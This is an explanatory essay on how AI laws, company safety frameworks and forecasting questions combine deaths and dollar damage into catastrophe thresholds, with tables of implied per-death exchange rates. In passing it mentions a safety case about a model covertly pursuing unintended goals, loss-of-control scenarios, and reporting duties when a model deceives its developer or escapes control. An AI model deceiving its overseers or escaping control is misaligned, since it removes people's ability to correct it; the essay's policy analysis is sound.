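# Defining AI-caused catastrophe: how deaths and economic damage are combined into one severity threshold

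## What a severity threshold is and the ways to build one

A severity threshold is the amount of harm at which a definition counts an event as a catastrophe. Such thresholds appear in laws on artificial intelligence (AI), AI companies' safety policies and forecasting questions about AI, and most measure harm in deaths and money. A typical threshold is 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. How the two measures are combined determines whether a cyberattack that kills nobody but causes $5 billion of damage counts as a catastrophe, and whether a crash that kills 60 people and destroys $600 million of property does.

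### What the line is for

Legislators need a severity threshold to specify when a legal duty applies. California's SB 53 (2025) covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It ties several duties to "catastrophic risk", which is roughly the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. A developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing risks of that size. It must also summarise its assessments when it releases a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses in-house. If such a harm happens, the developer must report it within 15 days of discovering it. Changing the threshold would change which risks all of these duties cover. Regardless of the threshold, a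 developer must also report any loss of control over a model that injures even one person.

Companies use a severity threshold to set the scope of their safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous model capabilities, the safeguards are meant to prevent "severe harm", which the policy defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set the threshold that high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it leaves smaller harms to its other safety work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* bases its definition of systemic risk on the same phrase.

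Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers never intended. DeepMind did not define severe harm, and its researchers had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026), written by six outside reviewers, argues that until society agrees, the company has to state what scale of harm it means, because nobody can review a safety claim without knowing what it rules out. That seems right. The reviewers then had to set a threshold themselves, and chose losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties (people killed or seriously injured) from a single incident.

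One of their own examples of severe harm from an ordinary software change falls below their limit. In the Knight Capital accident of 2012, faulty trading code sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million, which is less than half the limit.

Forecasters need a threshold because somebody must eventually declare whether the event happened. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, a question on a site that collects probabilities from the public, resolves to yes at 100 deaths "and/or" $1 billion of economic damage. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a question on a prediction market, has the same two numbers in its title, but its detailed rules count each death as $10 million toward a single total of $1 billion. A disaster with 60 deaths and $600 million of damage would therefore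 meet Manifold's threshold but not Metaculus'.

A severity threshold doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe may become before someone has to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores company policies, gave OpenAI's policy 0% on a criterion that requires a risk tolerance, meaning a numerical severity and probability, for every risk. OpenAI gives a severity, which the assessors considered vague, but no probability. California's legislators addressed likelihood without using numbers, by limiting the law to risks that are "foreseeable and material".

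### Four designs

Write N for the number of deaths an event causes and D for the damage in dollars. Nearly every threshold in use then follows one of these patterns:

- An either-or threshold has one limit for deaths, n, and one for money, d. An event counts if N ≥ n or D ≥ d.
- A summed threshold gives each death a money value, v, adds the result to the damage and compares the total with one limit, T. An event counts if D + vN ≥ T.
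- A deaths-only threshold ignores economic loss. An event counts if N ≥ n, whatever D is.
- A graded scale is a table that rates each kind of harm by level, from negligible to catastrophic, without adding the kinds together.

N sometimes includes people who are seriously injured as well as those who die. SB 53 and OpenAI's policy both define it this way, so an event can reach their N with few deaths or none.

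A deaths-only threshold can also be set as a share of the population. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, defined a global catastrophe as an event in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die before it ends. Today that would be over 800 million people. The same survey used an either-or threshold, 50 deaths or $100 billion, for smaller "harm events".

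Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, took the idea behind the summed threshold further and expressed everything in money. They collected twelve scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, and used the economic impact of each as a stand-in for how many people it affects and how badly. Their reasoning was that disasters which hurt more people, or hurt them more severely, tend to cost more. They placed the scenarios on a logarithmic scale that runs from 0 at $1 to 100 at $550 trillion, the region where human extinction sits:

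score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

For their lower boundary, Stix and colleagues used the $1 billion threshold for national-level events from a 2011 US government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation to about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. They do not measure deaths separately, and they acknowledge that economic impact may not be the perfect proxy.

Graded scales rate each kind of harm separately. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks using a table of ten kinds of harm, each with five levels. The top level means more than a million deaths for physical harm and at least $100 billion for financial loss. The table also covers harms that people don't usually measure in deaths or dollars, such as damage to privacy, civil rights or democratic norms.

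When an event could do several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to the project's web page from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Levels are not added together, so an event that reaches the middle level in all ten columns stays at the middle level. For deciding what counts as a catastrophe, the top row of the table works like an either-or threshold with ten limits instead of two, because reaching any one of them is enough. The graded scale mainly adds lower levels and columns for harms that have no price. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* applies a similar scale with 13 kinds of harm to reported incidents. Each incident gets a separate rating for each kind and can appear in several of the tracker's counts.

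A table like this still implicitly compares deaths with dollars, because putting a million deaths and a $100 billion loss in the same row treats them as roughly equally severe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that entries in one row may not be equivalent. They give the example of permanent authoritarian rule, which shares a row with one million deaths but might belong closer to 100 million.

### Two cut-offs and a slope

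The thresholds can be drawn on a chart with deaths on the horizontal axis, dollars on the vertical axis and a dot for each event. An either-or threshold is a vertical line at n deaths and a horizontal line at d dollars, and an event counts if it reaches either line. A summed threshold is a sloping line from T on the dollar axis to T/v on the death axis, and every event on or above it counts. A deaths-only threshold is just the vertical line.

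If the two designs agree at the edges, so that T = d and v = d/n, the sloping line cuts the box from corner to corner. Any event that passes the either-or test then also passes the summed test, because n deaths alone are worth vn = d. Events in the upper triangle of the box, which have a fair amount of both harms, pass only the summed test. The crash with 60 deaths and $600 million of damage is one of them, because at $10 million per death its total is $1.2 billion.

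When the death limit and the damage limit are each worth d, the threshold for the combined total, the two designs can disagree only about events with totals between d and 2d. An event below both limits has less than d in damage and deaths worth less than d, so its total is under 2d. With limits of 100 deaths and $1 billion, the range of possible disagreement is $1 billion to $2 billion, which is narrow compared with the range of the scenarios that Stix and colleagues plotted, $30 billion to $550 trillion.

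The two tests disagree more when v differs from d/n. If T stays at $1 billion but v is $1 million per death, an event that causes no other damage needs 1,000 deaths to pass the summed test but only 100 to pass the either-or test. In practice, the difference between the tests therefore depends mostly on the value assigned to a death, and much less on the shape of the line.

### The implied exchange rate

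An either-or threshold has no explicit price of a death, but anyone can work one out. The implied exchange rate is the money limit divided by the death limit, d/n, in dollars per death. For 100 deaths or $1 billion:

$1,000,000,000 / 100 = $10 million per death

The Metaculus question has this pair of limits, as did an earlier draft of SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis, before the limit for people fell to 50. The rate means that 100 deaths with no damage and $1 billion of damage with no deaths get the same label and, in a law, trigger the same duties, not that the drafters would trade a life for $10 million.

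Government agencies already use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. The US Department of Transportation describes it as the extra cost people would bear for safety improvements that, taken together, prevent one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which also uses such estimates, explains that they do not put a price on any particular person's life.

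The economist Charles Jones writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that American policymakers value existing lives at around $10 million each. Pairing 100 deaths with $1 billion in damage gives almost exactly that value per death. The creator of the Manifold question wrote the $10 million figure into its rules. For Metaculus and the California draft, the match could just as well come from someone picking two round numbers.

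Inflation can also change an implied exchange rate, even if the definition stays the same. SB 53 has a flat limit of $1 billion. As prices rise, smaller disasters reach that limit while the limit for people stays at 50, so the rate falls in real terms. To adjust for inflation, Stix and colleagues raised a $1 billion figure from a 2011 document to $1.4 billion for 2025. The Metaculus question avoids the problem by using 2021 dollars.

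People who set severity thresholds disagree about whether deaths and money can be measured in the same unit. A summed threshold only makes sense if they can. People who think they can't tend to prefer counting deaths alone or using a graded scale. With an either-or threshold, the author doesn't have to take a position. The question gets harder as events get larger. The scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook* tops out at $550 trillion. Divided among more than eight billion people, that is less than $70,000 each, or less than a hundredth of the value usually placed on one life in the United States.

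The thresholds also differ in which losses they count. California's monetary threshold covers damage to or loss of property, including intangible property. OpenAI and Metaculus use the broader term "economic damage". Manifold's rules generally exclude stock market swings. If an AI failure damaged no property but stopped a country's businesses for a week, the loss might be very small under a property threshold but many billions of dollars under a definition that includes lost output.

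## The view that either deaths or damage should be enough

The either-or threshold is the most common design. California, New York and Illinois use it in their laws on advanced AI models, OpenAI uses it in two of its main safety documents, and it appears in several forecasting questions about AI disasters. The reasons for choosing it are mostly practical.

### The practical case

With an either-or threshold, one number can be enough to show that an event counts. If a model helps someone plan a chemical attack that kills 60 people, a California official can conclude that the attack passed the limit of 50 deaths without estimating the clean-up costs. This is useful because reporting deadlines are short. California gives developers 15 days to report such an event, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives them 72 hours from when they have good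 reason to believe it happened. The death toll from a sudden attack is usually clear within days, while the cost of the damage can take months to work out. After a cyberattack, the financial loss is often clear first. A bank can count stolen money quickly, but it might take a long statistical study to find out whether patients died because a hospital's computers were down.

The advantage over a summed threshold is smaller than it looks, though. At $10 million per death, 100 deaths make $1 billion, so an official using a summed threshold could stop counting there too. A summed threshold takes more work when an event falls below both limits. Suppose 60 people die and estimates of the damage run from $300 million to $500 million. The total is then between $900 million and $1.1 billion, so whether the event counts depends on which estimate is right. Under an either-or threshold of 100 deaths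 or $1 billion, it doesn't count whichever estimate is right.

An either-or threshold also makes it easier to assess disasters that haven't happened, which are what laws like SB 53 mostly deal with. Developers assess risks one threat at a time, and each threat tends to have its own natural unit, such as deaths for engineered diseases or dollars for attacks on payment systems. With an either-or threshold, the people who study each threat can use the unit they know without converting their estimates into the other.

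An either-or threshold also spares legislators from putting a price on a life. A state that wanted a summed threshold would have to write a dollar figure per death into its statute, and probably another per serious injury, then defend both and keep them up to date. Legislators can support "50 people or $1 billion" whether they think no sum of money can be compared with a life or would readily use $10 million per death.

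Finally, an either-or threshold counts disasters that do only one kind of harm. A threshold based only on deaths would leave out a purely financial cyberattack, and one based only on damage would leave out a nerve agent attack that kills 200 people but destroys no buildings.

### How the wording developed in state law

California's first attempt, SB 1047, initially measured harm differently depending on its cause, rather than accepting either deaths or damage in every case. An early version, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, required "mass casualties" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, it required at least $500 million of damage, and the same figure applied to actions by a model that would be crimes if a human committed them.

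By the time the bill passed, deaths and damage had become alternative ways to meet its threshold. The technology law blog Inside Global Tech summarised the bill's "critical harms" as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damages. The Assembly approved the bill by 41 votes to 9 in August 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

The definition of critical harm mattered a great deal because the California Legislature's *SB 1047* was much stricter than the laws that followed it. *SB 1047* barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The definition included "mass casualties" but gave no number, so the bill implies no exchange rate between casualties and economic damage. With the bill's damage threshold of $500 million, the rate would be $10 million per person if mass casualties meant 50 people, and $500,000 if it meant 1,000.

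Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, he agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted a law based on better evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. He then convened a group of experts, and in 2025 Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, carried a narrower bill, SB 53, that drew on their report.

In July 2025, SB 53 defined catastrophic risk using a threshold of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The harm had to come from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September, the threshold for people had fallen to more than 50. The money threshold was still $1 billion, but it now applied to damage to or loss of property,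 and all the harm had to come from a single incident. That last change makes the law narrower, because thousands of small frauds run by a model over a year might have counted as a course of conduct but would be much harder to call a single incident.

It's not clear why legislators halved the threshold for the number of people harmed. In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the main changes the bill's supporters had made to answer opponents. They had dropped a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue at which the heavier duties begin from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. These changes reduce what the law covers or requires, while the lower threshold, which isn't on the list, brings more risks under the law. Legislators may have lowered it in exchange for the narrower wording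 elsewhere, but that's a guess. The committee's summaries of the bill give both sets of thresholds without a reason, and the findings at the start of the enacted law discuss catastrophic risks without explaining the numbers.

Those summaries also describe the limits as "100 deaths" and "50 deaths", but the bill counts serious injuries too. If a model helped someone release a toxic gas that killed five people and seriously injured 46, the total would be 51, which is over the limit of 50 even though only five people died.

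New York also lowered its threshold from 100 people to more than 50. The RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in 2025, set limits of 100 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. A 2026 amendment replaced that text with a definition that matches California's almost word for word. Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). A note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027.

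SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, supports this. All three states count deaths and serious injuries together, set the threshold at more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, and exclude falls in share prices. They also count a harm only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. If an AI system running a chemical plant made an accidental error that killed 200 people, the event would probably not qualify, even though the death toll is four times the threshold.

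The shared wording lets developers use one risk assessment for all three states. But the states' agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right, because New York and Illinois adopted California's existing definition rather than independently judging where catastrophe begins.

New York and Illinois have a better way than California to revisit the death and damage thresholds. California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review some of the law's definitions every year, but only those that decide which models and developers the law covers, so the review leaves out the definition of catastrophic risk. The agencies in New York and Illinois must publish annual reports, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively, that include any changes they recommend to the law, including its thresholds.

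A different Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead use an either-or threshold to limit developers' liability. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would exempt a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, followed the protocol, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. A developer whose model caused 99 deaths and $900 million of damage would get no protection from the bill, but it could be immune if one more person died.

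The practical case for accepting either kind of harm depends partly on what the threshold triggers. An either-or threshold brings more disasters under public scrutiny if it triggers a duty to report, but it leaves more victims with nobody to sue if it triggers immunity. Someone who supports "50 people or $1 billion" in a reporting law could reasonably want much higher limits in a liability law, or none.

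Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly has the same thresholds that SB 53 had in July 2025: more than 100 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators seem to reuse each other's drafts often, so a state can adopt another state's number without adopting the reasons for it.

### OpenAI's two lines

OpenAI uses two either-or thresholds of very different sizes. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* sets its threshold at more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damage or losses from one incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the *Preparedness Framework* thresholds are about 40 times higher for people and 200 times higher for money.

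OpenAI says it wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations, including those under SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It uses the *Preparedness Framework* to set its own approach to the most serious risks, and notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. This seems reasonable, since a company can follow the law on billion-dollar risks and still want its best people to work on risks hundreds of times larger.

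Confusingly, the two documents use "severe harm" to mean different things. A cyberattack that did $50 billion of damage and killed nobody would be severe harm under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but would fall well short of it under the *Preparedness Framework*.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* also mentions only deaths, whereas SB 53 includes serious injuries. OpenAI probably didn't mean to apply a narrower test than the law. Its definition "includes" risks above those limits, which leaves room for others, and the company presents the document as covering catastrophic risks as California defines them. Still, anyone who relied on OpenAI's wording alone would leave out an attack that seriously injured 80 people and killed none.

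OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability most closely only if the harm it could cause is severe and the capability passes four further tests. There has to be a plausible way for the capability to cause the harm, and OpenAI has to be able to measure the capability. The harm must be one that people couldn't already cause with the tools available in 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to repair, so a slow, reversible harm would fail this test even if it cost $500 billion.

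### The implied exchange rates side by side

Either-or thresholds are older than the current laws. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković used one in the introduction to their book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They suggested that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses would count as a global catastrophe and that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion would not, and they left the range in between undecided. In both pairs, the dollar figure equals $1 million per death.

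Forecasting questions vary more. Besides its question about 100 deaths or $1 billion, Metaculus has a version with higher thresholds of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, a question by the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini on the prediction market Manifold, has no fixed threshold. Forecasters estimate the size of the worst AI disaster, measured as X thousand deaths or X billion dollars of damage within three days. Because X is the same for both, one death is equivalent to $1 million of damage at every size.

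The table below lists these definitions from highest to lowest implied exchange rate. It includes the limits the outside reviewers chose when assessing Google DeepMind's safety case. Where a definition counts the injured as well as the dead, the rate is in dollars per casualty.

| Definition | Limit for people | Limit for money | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, "harm event" | 50 deaths | $100 billion | $2 billion |
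| Metaculus, larger question | 1,000 deaths | $200 billion | $200 million |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | about $100 million |
| SB 53 as enacted, the amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | more than 50 deaths | $1 billion | $20 million |
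| SB 53 in July 2025 | more than 100 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | $10 million |
| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Metaculus, smaller question | 100 deaths | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case | 100 to 1,000 deaths | $1 billion | $1 million to $10 million |
| Carlini's question | X thousand deaths | X billion dollars | $1 million |
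| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion | $1 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, top level | more than 1 million deaths | more than $100 billion | $100,000 |
| SB 1047 | "mass casualties" | $500 million | none |

The highest rate is 20,000 times the lowest. Some of the figures are rough. OpenAI's $100 million comes from dividing $200 billion by 2,000, and other readings of "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" give about $20 million to $450 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure comes from the institute's summary of its question, which is at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damages.

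The $20 million figure for the three state laws is a rate per casualty, and casualties include serious injuries as well as deaths. If an attack seriously injures three people for each person it kills, it reaches 50 casualties with about 12 or 13 deaths. Dividing $1 billion by 12.5 gives $80 million for each death and the three injuries that accompany it. A law that counts injuries therefore gives more weight to protecting people than its rate suggests, and how much more depends on the kind of disaster.

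The implied exchange rate also has a use that involves no moral judgement, because it predicts which of the two limits a growing disaster will reach first. Take a kind of disaster that does b dollars of damage for each death, however large it gets. It reaches the money limit, d, when it has killed d/b people, and it reaches the death limit when it has killed n. The money limit comes first if

d/b < n, which is the same as b > d/n

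A disaster reaches the money limit first if it costs more per death than the exchange rate implied by the two limits, and the death limit first if it costs less.

The Forecasting Research Institute's question sets its limits at 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, which is $2 billion per death. The money limit matters only for disasters that do over $100 billion of damage and kill fewer than 50 people. Such disasters will be rare, so the question works mostly like a deaths-only threshold of 50. The top level used by Saeri and colleagues, a million deaths or $100 billion of losses, works almost like a damage-only threshold. A disaster would reach a million deaths before $100 billion of losses only if it cost less than $100,000 per death, and a disaster that killed on that scale would probably do far more economic damage than that. In both cases one of the two limits rarely matters, so the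 definition loses much of the benefit of having two.

The three state laws do better on this test. Their limits are set at a ratio of $20 million per casualty, so a weapon that kills people without damaging property reaches the casualty limit first, while a large theft or destructive cyberattack reaches the money limit first. The laws seem to be aimed at these kinds of harm.

### Whether the rule sets a silent price on life

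Critics can fairly complain that an either-or threshold implies a price on life that nobody has to defend. California's implied price doubled from $10 million to $20 million per casualty between July and September 2025, without anyone having to argue that a life had become twice as valuable. If the price had been written into the bill, as a summed threshold requires, legislators would have had to explain the change. It's also hard to think of a reason why a death should be worth $2 billion in one of the table's surveys about AI risk and $100,000 in another.

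One reply is that the two limits are separate triggers, and that nobody claimed they were equally bad. SB 53 supports this, because it attaches the same legal consequence to events of very different severity. A California developer has the same 15 days to report a loss of control that injures one person as it has to report a catastrophe, although legislators obviously don't think one injury is as bad as 51 deaths. One injury from a model that has escaped control is worth reporting as an early warning. The law even requires a report when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, whether or not there is any injury or damage.

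The reply is right about what the legislators meant, but some pairs of limits are still better than others. Suppose a legislator thinks that 50 deaths are much worse than $1 billion of damage. They presumably also think that 45 deaths are worse than $1.1 billion of damage. But under SB 53 the risk of 45 deaths, with no other serious injuries, is not catastrophic, while the risk of a $1.1 billion theft is. The legislator has voted for a rule that includes the milder event and leaves out the worse one. This happens whenever the rule's implied exchange rate between deaths and damage differs from the person's own, and the bigger the difference, the more events the rule ranks in the wrong order.

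Someone could avoid this conclusion by denying that deaths and money can be compared. If they can't, it makes no sense to call 45 deaths worse than a $1.1 billion theft, so no event is on the wrong side of the threshold. I doubt that many people could stick to this position in practice.

If a bill set its limits at 50 deaths or $1 million in damage, most people would object that $1 million is far too low to stand beside 50 deaths. They would also object to 50 deaths or $50 trillion, because the dollar figure would be far too high. Both objections rely on a comparison between lives and money, which may be very rough but is enough to rule out some pairs of limits.

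A better defence is that a threshold doesn't always have to rank harms correctly, because how much a misclassified event matters depends on what the threshold is for. Under the three state laws, when a harm meets the threshold, a developer mainly has to assess the risk of it, publish how it handles that risk and report the harm if it happens. If the threshold includes a few thefts that are less bad than some of the accidents it excludes, the result is some extra paperwork. Legislators could sensibly accept that in return for a rule that officials can apply quickly.

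That defence is much weaker when a threshold is meant to sort harms by size. The high bar in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* can't direct attention to the worst risks unless its two limits are roughly equally bad. The same applies to the levels that Saeri and colleagues used to find out which AI risks are most severe. Carlini's question uses the same X for deaths and dollars, so it treats a thousand deaths and $1 billion as equally harmful at every point on the scale.

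American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which gives a rough idea of how far off each definition might be. At that value, 51 deaths come to $510 million, about half of the $1 billion limit in the state laws. The laws are therefore about twice as sensitive to deaths as to property damage, and somewhat more than that when injuries are counted, which many people would think is about right.

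The definitions at the two ends of the table are harder to defend. In the Forecasting Research Institute's question, 50 deaths count as a harm event, but $99 billion of damage with no deaths doesn't, even though that damage equals 9,900 deaths at $10 million per death. In the scale used by Saeri and colleagues, a $100 billion loss is "catastrophic", while half a million deaths are only "severe", one level down. At $10 million per death, the loss equals only 10,000 deaths. The scale's lower levels, as MIT FutureTech sets them out, use a different rate. The "severe" level begins at 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death, ten times the rate at the catastrophic level.

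People who set either-or thresholds could avoid the worst of this by dividing the money limit by the death limit before they publish. They would only need to check that they can accept which events the thresholds misclassify, not endorse the result as the price of a life. To match $10 million per death, the Forecasting Research Institute would lower its money limit to $500 million. Saeri and colleagues would have to raise theirs to $10 trillion or lower their death limit to 10,000. It's much less obvious that they should, because agencies estimate the $10 million from what people pay to avoid small everyday risks, not from disasters that kill a million people.

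## The view that deaths should be converted into money and added

Anyone who sets a threshold by adding deaths to economic damage has to state openly how much money one death counts for. Few definitions of AI catastrophe do this. The clearest example comes from a prediction market, although governments have put a monetary value on deaths in other fields for decades.

### The Manifold rule

Manifold's question about a $1 billion AI incident counts each death as $10 million and covers only single events. Under the detailed rules, deaths and financial losses can reach the threshold in combination, although the title's wording, "$1b of losses or 100 lost lives", sounds as if one of them must reach it alone.

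The question's creator gives several examples of incidents that could qualify. One is a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves. The deaths alone come to exactly $1 billion, so the incident would meet both a summed threshold and an either-or threshold. Another is the crash of an aircraft flown by an AI, for which the two kinds of threshold can give different results. If the crash killed 92 people and destroyed a $100 million airliner, the total would be $920 million plus $100 million, or $1.02 billion, which meets Manifold's threshold. The crash would not meet an either-or threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

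Manifold's rules assign no dollar value to injuries, but a summed threshold could easily include them. If S is the number of serious injuries and u is the value of each, the test D + vN ≥ T becomes D + vN + uS ≥ T. Whoever sets the threshold can then choose how much an injury counts relative to a death, which a simple casualty count doesn't allow. If a death is worth $10 million and a serious injury a tenth of that, the gas release with five deaths and 46 serious injuries, which exceeds SB 53's limit, comes to $96 million, less than a tenth of Manifold's limit.

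Other measures of AI catastrophe are similar to a summed threshold but not quite the same. Stix and colleagues use a dollar scale but don't price deaths separately. Carlini's question, which asks about X thousand deaths or X billion dollars of damage, is ambiguous about whether to add the two. A disaster with 600 deaths and $600 million of damage has an X of 0.6 if forecasters take the larger figure, and 1.2 if they add the two. On Manifold's version of the question, traders bet on bands of X, one of which ends at 1, so after such a disaster, traders who had bet on different bands could both think they had won.

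### What a sum counts that two limits miss

When the two designs agree about events that do only one kind of harm (T = d and v = d/n), dividing everything by the money limit, d, makes them easy to compare:

- Summed threshold: D/d + N/n ≥ 1
- Either-or threshold: D/d ≥ 1 or N/n ≥ 1

Each fraction is the event's deaths or economic damage divided by the corresponding limit. A summed threshold adds the two fractions, while an either-or threshold uses only the larger one, so the summed threshold also counts some events that fall short of both limits.

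If the limits are 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and 100 deaths are valued at $1 billion, each death counts as $10 million. A disaster with 60 deaths and $0.5 billion of damage then totals $1.1 billion, so it passes a summed threshold of $1 billion without reaching either limit separately. A disaster with 99 deaths and $0.99 billion of damage also falls short of both limits, but its total is $1.98 billion.

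Another disaster might kill 100 people and do no damage. The either-or threshold would count it but exclude the second disaster, which has only one death fewer and $990 million more damage. If this classification tracked severity, one extra death would have to outweigh $990 million in damage, which is hard to reconcile with the $10 million per death that the same pair of limits implies.

The gap grows if a definition has more limits. With a third limit for, say, environmental damage, an event could fall just short of all three and still have a total close to 3d.

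### Where the price of a death comes from

Anyone who wants a summed threshold needs a value for v, and the usual source is the value of a statistical life (VSL). EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains it with an example. Suppose 100,000 people each face an extra risk of 1 in 100,000 of dying in the next year, and on average they would pay $100 each to remove it. Removing the risk would prevent one expected death in the group, and together the group would pay

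100,000 × $100 = $10 million

If people would pay only $10 each, the VSL would be $1 million.

Economists estimate what people would pay in two main ways. One is to study people's choices, especially which jobs they take. If two jobs are identical except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more, workers who are just willing to take the riskier job are accepting $1,000 for that risk. This implies a VSL of $10 million. Real jobs also differ in skill, location and hours, so researchers compare many workers and use statistics to isolate the extra pay for danger. They can apply similar methods to purchases of smoke alarms, bike helmets and airbags.

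The other way is to ask people directly in carefully structured surveys. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, American agencies rely mainly on wage studies, while European agencies tend to prefer surveys. Both methods have weaknesses. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, and people who answer surveys aren't spending real money.

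The EPA's current default value of a statistical life is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, based on 21 studies of wages and five of survey answers. Analysts update the figure to the year they are studying and use it whatever the age or income of the people at risk. The agency was much less certain in 1983, when its first guidance gave a range from $0.7 million to $12.9 million in 2001 dollars.

Researchers have learned much more since then. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) cites a recent review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that compared 277 studies from 49 countries.

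### The values agencies use

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, with figures updated since) puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises the figure as prices and real incomes grow.

American agencies disagree less than they used to about the value of a statistical life. In 2009 the Department of Transportation used $6.0 million and EPA used nearly $7.9 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. For 2021, Shulman and Thornley give $11.8 million for Transportation, about $12.2 million for EPA and about $12.1 million for the Department of Health and Human Services. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the Department of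 Transportation's own range for 2021 ran from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

British health policy offers a less direct comparison. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost, has long used a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, meaning a year of life in full health. At those rates, preventing the death of someone with 40 healthy years ahead would be worth £0.8 million to £1.2 million before discounting. Shulman and Thornley argue that the range has no principled basis and that better-founded estimates of the value of a year of life are higher.

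The choice of v can determine whether an event counts as a catastrophe. For several values of v, the table shows how many deaths alone would reach $1 billion, and the total for the disaster with 60 deaths and $0.5 billion of damage.

| Value per death | Where it comes from | Deaths that reach $1 billion alone | Total for 60 deaths and $0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | the rate implied by Carlini's question | 1,000 | $0.56 billion |
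| $7 million | bottom of Transportation's 2021 range | 143 | $0.92 billion |
| $10 million | Manifold's rules | 100 | $1.10 billion |
| $12.2 million | EPA, 2021 | 82 | $1.23 billion |
| $14.2 million | Transportation, 2025 | 71 | $1.35 billion |
| $16.5 million | top of Transportation's 2021 range | 61 | $1.49 billion |

The disaster meets the threshold if each death is valued at about $8.3 million or more. All three agencies' main estimates are above that, but the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range is not.

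The table also shows that updating v every year while leaving T alone would lower the number of deaths needed to reach the threshold. At the department's 2012 value, it would take 110 deaths to reach $1 billion, compared with 71 at the 2025 value. To keep the number of deaths constant, T would have to rise at the same rate as v. Raising T only with inflation wouldn't be enough, because official values of v also rise with real incomes.

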